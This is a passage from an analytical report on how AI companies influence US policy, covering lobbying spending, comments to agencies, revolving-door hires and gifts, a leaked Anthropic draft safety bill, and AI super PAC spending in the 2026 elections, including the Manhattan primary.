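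A gift's share of a campaign's money matters too. In Colombia the looser cap let one or two people supply a large part of a mayor's campaign money. Federal caps already prevent this in American congressional races. Even a corporate PAC's full $10,000 would have been only about a tenth of 1 per cent of the $9.9 million that Cait Conley raised in New York. Lowering the federal cap further would probably change little, because only donors to super PACs can still supply a large part of the money behind a candidate, and the courts have so far protected them from contribution limits.

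The Lithuanian evidence is more useful for understanding agencies, because the officials who apparently leaked the bids were civil servants with no campaigns to fund, and the companies had donated to parties. The donors' advantage was largest in the top and middle levels of the administration, where officials tend to be closest to politicians. In health care, the largest area of public purchasing, companies that had donated to the party chairing parliament's health committee were more likely to win contracts. Donations can therefore influence people who never receive them, and a limit on donations can reduce that influence.

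Some decisions about frontier AI developers resemble contracts more than laws because they affect one company, as when a government buys a company's models, exempts its product from a rule or decides whether to investigate it. A contribution limit could help somewhat in those cases, and so could a rule like G-37, which temporarily bars a donor from the business at stake. Such a rule would do much less about legislation. A state can exclude a bank from its bond sales for two years, but if a company donates to help weaken a safety law, the state can't easily apply the stronger version to that company alone.

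## How do AI developers influence policy besides election spending?

AI developers influence policy mainly through information. They know more about the technology than its regulators and supply much of the evidence, wording and expertise that lawmakers and agencies use. They also lobby, hire former officials and give money to projects linked to the president. Refusal pledges and contribution limits cover very little of this.

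### What experts saw in 2024

The most systematic account is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They contacted nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

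| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Publishing company safety policies that then frame the debate about regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings for officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that also depend on companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train a model |
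| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the people who really understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to support "like-minded candidates" |

AI developers influence the policy agenda before anyone writes a bill. They tell policymakers that rules would help China win an AI race, or host workshops on which risks deserve attention. They also steer discussion towards technical details, where they have the advantage. A former congressional staffer compared debating them on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

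The numbers reflect which channels the experts thought of and don't measure how much each one changes policy. The sample was small and not random. Most experts did not believe American AI policy was already captured, but many worried about the industry's influence.

The interviews also took place before AI companies became major election donors. A fifth expert said donations were not yet important but would probably become so. By September 2026, a small group of AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

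### Lobbying

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to a Public Citizen count that Wei and colleagues cite. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

Lobbying spending has kept growing, mostly at the newer companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other big technology company (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying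 as AI labs talk antitrust*). A company's total covers every subject it lobbies on, so much of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spend may be unrelated to AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 article from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The article reports a total of about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it from 2026.

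Both counts show spending rising steeply, but they disagree on the total. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million that quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, which would put the three-company total nearer $5 million. POGO may have added the fees of outside lobbying firms, which companies often already include in their own reports.

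OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $18 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, still far less than the $353 million spent on pharmaceutical lobbying in 2021. It was also only about a tenth of what the AI donors had given for the elections. Lobbying spending is usually far higher than campaign donations, but the reverse seems to be true in AI for now.

American spending reports don't show which lawmakers a company met. The European Commission registers its senior members' meetings, and 77 per cent of those about AI in 2023 were with industry, according to an expert Wei and colleagues interviewed. A company can also have a trade association argue for positions it would rather not argue for itself. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and the largest members tend to have the most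 control over an association's position. A developer can therefore support regulation in public while its association opposes it in private.

### What companies tell agencies

Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Companies with more staff and data than anyone else could use this procedure to swamp regulators with technical material, which scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies do this. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

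Companies wrote more comments than any other type of organisation, but in comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Companies mostly cited websites, while trade associations cited laws and government documents much more often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work between them.

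Organisations of every type cited their own work, but 38 of them, including ten businesses, made 55 per cent of these self-citations. Of the research that companies cited from their own work, 64 per cent had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably doesn't gain an information advantage through comments alone. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which nine experts described companies withholding information and only one described them overloading officials with it. However, counting citations misses the most valuable thing a developer can offer, which is unpublished knowledge of its own models. For example, a company can describe its safety test results without citing a source.

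The study also could not measure whether comments changed any rule, because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced one. Tran and colleagues review research on other subjects, which has mixed results. Businesses and other well-resourced commenters have had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a 2026 study of 854 rules found that in about two thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

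### Jobs and gifts

Officials who expect to work in the industry may favor it while they are in government. Wei and colleagues heard that many AI companies had hired lobbying firms staffed by former congressional aides. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, a 2023 meeting he held to help plan legislation. The hire may not explain this, since Microsoft was also one of the most important companies in AI.

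A French case has a clearer link to a policy. Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral, according to Birhane and colleagues. Two of the experts interviewed in 2024 independently brought up his case because he had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral from some requirements.

People also move from industry into government. In December 2024 President-elect Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior adviser on AI policy. Companies also fund some technical posts inside government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That could be because of industry influence or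 because better-informed offices write better rules.

The experts disagreed about whether such moves were already a serious problem in AI. Several expected them to become one after binding rules are adopted, because people who helped write the rules would be very valuable to the companies that must follow them.

AI developers can also win goodwill through gifts connected with the president. Amazon, Google, Meta and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, each gave $1 million to the committee that organised Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. Birhane and colleagues list these as gifts to his campaign and attribute Cook's to Apple, but companies may not give to campaigns. An inaugural committee can accept unlimited sums from companies, though it must disclose its larger donors. In October 2025 the White House also named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to a new ballroom.

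Such gifts came after Trump had won the election, so they make most sense as payment for access or goodwill, like donations to retiring members of Congress. Birhane and colleagues point out that the administration has since dropped hundreds of enforcement cases against companies and halted oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of financial data. But Trump favoured deregulation before the gifts, so we can't conclude from these decisions that the gifts influenced policy.

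### Permission to release a model

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

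The arrangement could make capture easier later, even though a government that takes a company's best products off the market doesn't look captured by that company. Officials decide about one developer at a time, under a framework that the administration was still refusing to explain in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Deciding privately when a model may go on sale gives officials the same freedom to play favourites as a negotiated bond sale. A developer on good terms with the White House might get its decision sooner, or officials might expect favours from a company that is waiting for a decision. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

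The effect on smaller rivals is also uncertain. If only the most capable models need approval, the burden falls on the leading companies. But if the capability threshold stays fixed while the technology improves, newcomers without lawyers or contacts in Washington will eventually need approval too.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

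- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the results.
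- Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

The bill would also override some state AI laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to prove to a court that a model is dangerous before stopping it.

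Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He also thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Under current law, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to remove Anthropic's models within days, and a requirement to go to court first could have slowed it down. Anthropic therefore had a recent commercial reason to want that requirement, although a company could also sincerely object to officials withdrawing products without having to justify it to a judge.

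A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would also have overridden state laws, for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

Anthropic first replied that the draft contained the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. After the criticism, it called the section on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some congressional offices had asked for legislative text. He had not read the text himself and said his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

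Even if congressional offices asked for the draft, it could still do harm, because an office that starts from a company's text also starts from the company's definitions and thresholds. The framework was public, but the draft's wording was not, and the dispute was largely about that wording. Offices might have adopted some of it without knowing what objections others would raise.

The episode was an attempt to influence Congress, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because no law changed. It fits McKay's finding that interest groups win favours more easily when those favours attract no bad publicity. Anthropic promised a revision within four days of the leak. Nothing suggests that campaign money got the draft into congressional offices, and a lawmaker who had refused all AI money could still have used the draft.

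### What captured AI policy would look like

The most common worry, shared by most of the experts in the 2024 interviews, is that industry influence will lead to weak AI regulation or none, for example through an exemption for particular companies. Federal preemption would fit this worry if it cancelled strong state rules and put little in their place. Some AI companies favour more oversight, as POGO notes, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, oversimplified when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

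Other critics share Stigler and Dickinson's fear that strict rules would shield established companies from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument against a central AI regulator, and adds that this can happen without corruption. It also notes that groups outside the industry, such as doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, stand to lose income to AI and could press the regulator to keep it out of their work.

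Only three of the experts in the 2024 interviews discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One said that developers did not yet have successful products to protect, which is no longer true. Another thought the idea made no sense because the billion-dollar cost of training a model already keeps most rivals out, but this doesn't apply to smaller companies that adapt existing models. A former congressional staffer gave a more plausible version, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law, so that only its competitors have to pay for changes. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some warnings about capture, since companies that oppose regulation often make them.

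Yew and Judge describe a third possibility, in which companies use safety work to hold off binding rules. In their account, a developer presents its tests for dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises about what it will do if a model passes a certain level, but tells lawmakers that the science of testing is too young for detailed legislation. Companies fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible, and lawmakers continue to put off legislation.

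A main example of developers' influence outside elections is the debate over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models. Anthropic argued that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Large parts of the technology industry fought the bill although it was narrow, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic signed safety testing agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute, which critics at AI Now see as evidence that officials were following the industry's lead. Google also asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts open-source systems unless they fall into the riskier categories.

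Yew and Judge's theory allows that safety techniques may be useful and that companies may be sincere about them. This makes it hard to test, because an honest company that thought testing was immature would have said the same thing in 2024. The policies companies support as the science improves are better evidence. Anthropic's 2026 draft would have put outside testing into law, which counts against the idea that it only wants voluntary rules. But developers would have chosen and paid their own testers. Yew and Judge compare this kind of arrangement to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate their bonds. A ban on payment by result helps, but developers may still avoid rehiring an evaluator known to be strict.

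Of the three accounts, the fear of weak rules has the most support in American policy so far. The leaked draft set a high threshold for government action and included no licences for evaluators, which is closer to light regulation than to a barrier against rivals. The accounts can also overlap, since a weak federal law modelled on the largest developers' current practices could override stronger state laws and still cost smaller competitors more.

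### Which channels pledges and limits reach

| Channel | Refusal pledge | Contribution limit | Rules that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to candidates from company PACs and executives | Yes, if the wording covers executives | Yes | Already capped |
| Lobbying and draft legislation | No | No | Public registers of meetings |
| Agenda-setting and control of information | No | No | Mandatory disclosure by developers; more technical staff in government |
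| Comments to agencies | No | No | Comments are already mostly public |
| Funding of research and media | No | No | Independent funding |
| Jobs for former officials | No | No | Restrictions on work after leaving government |
| Gifts to inaugural committees and presidential projects | Only if a president promises to refuse them | Not at present | A cap or ban on such gifts |
| Super PACs and groups that hide their donors | No | No | Limits on outside spending, which the courts have blocked |

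Wei and colleagues proposed many of the alternative rules, which may not achieve much either. One expert thought disclosing meetings would help only slightly, and most experts doubted that transparency alone could curb industry influence. Restrictions on moving between industry and government also have a drawback, because government needs people who understand the technology, many of whom work at AI companies.

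Pledges and limits could still affect lobbying indirectly, since donations can help lobbyists reach lawmakers. The effect is probably weaker in AI, because lawmakers want to hear from the people who build the models. Some also want to be seen with them, according to the experts who named status as a channel of influence. The head of a leading AI company is therefore unlikely to need a $3,500 donation to get a meeting.

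## What did AI money do in the 2026 elections?

AI groups spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections and probably changed few of the results. More than a quarter of the money went into one Manhattan primary, and much of the rest supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. The spending could also affect policy by making lawmakers afraid to regulate AI. Fear is hard to observe, but lawmakers seem to have become more willing to take up the issue during 2026.

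### Who gave, and what they want

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It spends through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave the network $12.5 million, according to Kofsky (2026) in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to filings cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The firm is a large investor in OpenAI, and Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, puts the total tied to the firm at $100 million. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network.

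Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Public First, its main rival, wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group. Three super PACs work with it: one for both parties, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values). The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

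Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), the group may not use either donation to influence any candidate's election. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a group that pays for public education with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, which can spend it on candidates. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million, so people at OpenAI have funded both sides.

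The networks' stated positions overlap. Both support some safeguards, especially for children, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denies that it opposes all state laws. Carson accepts federal preemption if Congress first agrees on a comprehensive approach. The harder dispute is whether Congress should override state laws before it has much to replace them with. By Carpenter and Moss's test, either network's success could be capture, since weak rules would suit Leading the Future's donors and strict ones might suit a company that already complies with them.

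Meta has concentrated on state elections, where its preferred candidates would vote on state AI laws. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reports, citing the New York Times, that the company plans to spend that sum through four committees. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. The other two are the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The spending started in Illinois and in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, told Quartz that the company was worried about a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* lists $2.8 million received and $1.4 million spent by that committee, a small part of the announced sum. The $79 million total excludes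 all of this money because it covers only House and Senate races.

Anthropic also formed a conventional corporate PAC in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Its contributions are capped and very small compared with the super PAC money.

### The Manhattan primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary usually decides who represents it, and Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement left the seat open. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir data scientist, entered the race in October 2025. He had written the RAISE Act, a state bill that requires large AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents.

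In November, Leading the Future promised to stop Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after persuading lawmakers to weaken its reporting duties and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the final law but continued to oppose Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

An early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Later ones attacked his character, mentioning that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. Public First's advertisements presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect Bores.

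Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from Leading the Future and Public First together, which leaves about $13 million from Public First. Other totals run as high as $29 million because they include more groups that supported Bores. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen launched one of them, You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a republished NPR report. Another, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million. Its biggest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

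Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

Bores lost after $8 million of attacks, but it's unclear whether the attacks caused his loss. Lasher was the favourite, and his former boss Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores's AI supporters also outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. The attacks may even have helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

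Calvin's argument has the same weakness as the claim that the money defeated Bores. Over the same months, Bores became better known, attracted sympathy as a target and received many millions of dollars in friendly advertising, and any of these could explain his rise. Comparing polls from before and after each wave of advertisements could partly separate these effects, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

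Even if the attacks caused Bores's defeat, Leading the Future gained little. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, OpenAI's incoming head of strategic futures, suggested afterwards that the network might have done better to support Bores.

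### Safe seats and contested races in November

Reports on the November results often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, partly because Andreessen Horowitz has funded both. White (2026) puts the total for the two industries at $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. She later attributed about $170 million of it to crypto groups in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

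By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which the two industries had spent money. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of them. The table uses White's figures to separate the two industries' spending in the races where AI groups spent money, and adds Ohio for comparison.

| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Winner |
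|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | None listed | $64 million against Sherrod Brown (D) and for Jon Husted (R) | Brown |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | None listed | Troy Jackson (D) |
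| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | $700,000 for Hinson | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | None listed | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | More than $200,000 for Marques and against Shomari Figures (D) | Figures |
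| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, from Guardrails Alliance | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | $13.9 million for Ricketts or against Dan Osborn (independent) | Ricketts |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from You Can Push Back | None listed | Rutinel |

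Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by tech workers, to press for tougher rules.

Most of the $74.7 million spent backing losing candidates came from the crypto industry, and about $64 million of it was spent in Ohio. AI groups spent about $7 million backing losing candidates in South Carolina, Michigan, Maine, Iowa, Kansas and Alabama, less than a tenth of their spending over the cycle. Their largest loss in November was in South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan puts Leading the Future's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does.

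A general swing against Republicans explains most of these results without any backlash against AI money. The six losing candidates were all Republicans, in an election that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent very little. One reason to read the results as opposition to AI is that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day.

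By 26 October, the AI super PAC networks had mostly stayed out of close races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. In the general election, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, 31 per cent of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of election filings. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races, and nearly all of that was apparently for Graham.

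Spending on favourites produces high win rates. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported by July, 25 had won their primaries and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which she first described in the crypto industry. The main crypto network, Fairshake, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

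Both networks explain the results in ways that suit them. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it had backed in close races also lost. Carson had earlier described Bores's defeat as a tactical loss but a strategic victory. Leading the Future said in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", a goal that safe seats serve as well as contested ones. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

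Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the networks avoided close races because they underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, though, and most voters never learn who paid for an advertisement.

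### Payments through Delaware companies

A super PAC has to report whom it pays as well as who funds it. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million from December to October to Summit Ridge Media Group, a Delaware company. Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. Each company supposedly bought airtime, produced advertisements and consulted, among other work.

Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that two AI super PACs had hidden their real suppliers by paying them through two other companies. The super PACs had each sent these companies more than 90 per cent of their spending. Both companies had registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested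 that some suppliers may not want the public to know that they work for the AI industry. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC can't rule on the complaint because it doesn't have enough commissioners to act.

The arrangement hides the people the network paid, but the network's filings list its donors. Public First has the opposite gap, because its super PACs report their donors but the non-profit behind them does not have to report its own. Anthropic is the non-profit's only disclosed donor, and it disclosed the gifts itself.

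### Why winning may not be the aim

An industry can benefit from helping a lawmaker who would have won anyway, because she may still be grateful. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author interviewed political consultants, reports that members with no chance of losing still want money, partly out of habit and partly because they can give their own campaign funds to colleagues in exchange for goodwill. They can't pass on a super PAC's spending, but they may still remember who paid for it.

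This helps explain why most of the advertisements didn't mention AI. In one, an Anthropic-backed super PAC told Utah Republicans that Donald Trump had said Celeste Maloy "will never let you down". Another praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. American Mission presented Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Voters learn nothing about AI policy from these advertisements, but the candidates know who paid for them. Sledge told The Intercept (2026) that the AI, crypto and gambling industries expect the friends they elect to remember the spending.

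The other motive is to create the fear of retaliation that Stigler described, since defeating one critic may silence many others. At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in cash, enough for about four more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. It couldn't have attacked every lawmaker who supported AI rules, but none of them could know whether they would be targeted.

Crypto had already tried this strategy. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, according to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). All three lost. The attacks on Porter accused her of mistreating her staff and didn't mention crypto. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of crypto token, that the industry wanted. Nobody can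 prove that the money caused any of this, and Porter might have lost anyway, but lawmakers can fear such spending if they believe it might have mattered.

Piper thinks the strategy failed with AI because voters pay attention to AI, whereas few cared about crypto. When an industry attacks a candidate over a subject voters care about, the candidate can campaign on the attack, as Bores did. The evidence that voters care about AI is mixed. In a March NBC News poll, 57 per cent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but the research firm Blue Rose found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, even after rising more than any other issue. Piper's argument may therefore apply mainly to races like the one in Manhattan, where heavy spending made AI a central subject.

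Crypto's reputation suffered in 2026 when Brown returned to the Senate after the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White points out that much of these groups' influence in Congress depends on lawmakers fearing them.

### Did anyone change position?

There is no well-documented case of a lawmaker dropping or softening a position on AI because of a super PAC's threat. The closest candidate is the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul weakened within weeks of Leading the Future's promise to defeat the bill's author. But ordinary lobbying could have produced the changes, which brought the law closer to the California law that AI companies were already preparing to follow. No public evidence links her decision to the super PAC.

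Some candidates may have adjusted their positions to attract support. Kofsky found that Gober, Buckhout and another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, all had similar statements on their websites about not letting China win the AI race, which is one of Leading the Future's main arguments. All three received more than $500,000 from one of its affiliates and won their primaries. As with other donors, the network could have picked people who already agreed with it. Knowing when the statements first appeared would help settle this.

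More of the evidence points the other way. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won in June. Representative Lori Trahan, who reportedly wants a leadership post among House Democrats, joined the Republican Jay Obernolte on a bill that would let the government intervene in the release of AI models. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes members taking up AI because it makes them more prominent. Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them, though he heads Public First and has an interest in saying so.

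OpenAI and the Trump administration also became more favourable to regulation between November 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI now supports mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Carson said that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He may be right, but new models with alarming hacking abilities appeared in the same months and also gave everyone a reason to reconsider. The same article quotes a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores. If lawmakers believe that, they have much less reason to fear the group.

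These examples can't rule out deterrence, because a lawmaker who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. One test would compare how many AI bills members with and without competitive primaries sponsored before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. If the threat worked, sponsorship should have fallen among members with competitive primaries relative to the others. Nobody seems to have run this test yet. Lawmakers may also face a new threat from Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks. It plans to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group has said it will spend at least $100 million, according to a New York Times report cited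 by Kofsky.

Public First uses rewards in a similar way. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly signalling to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them against pushing regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support them if they push it. If some lawmakers have become bolder because Anthropic's allies will defend them, money is influencing AI policy there too.

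### Is this democracy working?

David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, gives the most favourable account of the spending. He told ABC News in April that the groups were trying to convince voters whom to elect, not spending secretly or paying bribes. "This might actually be democracy functioning really well," he said. Companies have always tried to shape regulation, and he thinks the difference now is that the big ones disagree with each other.

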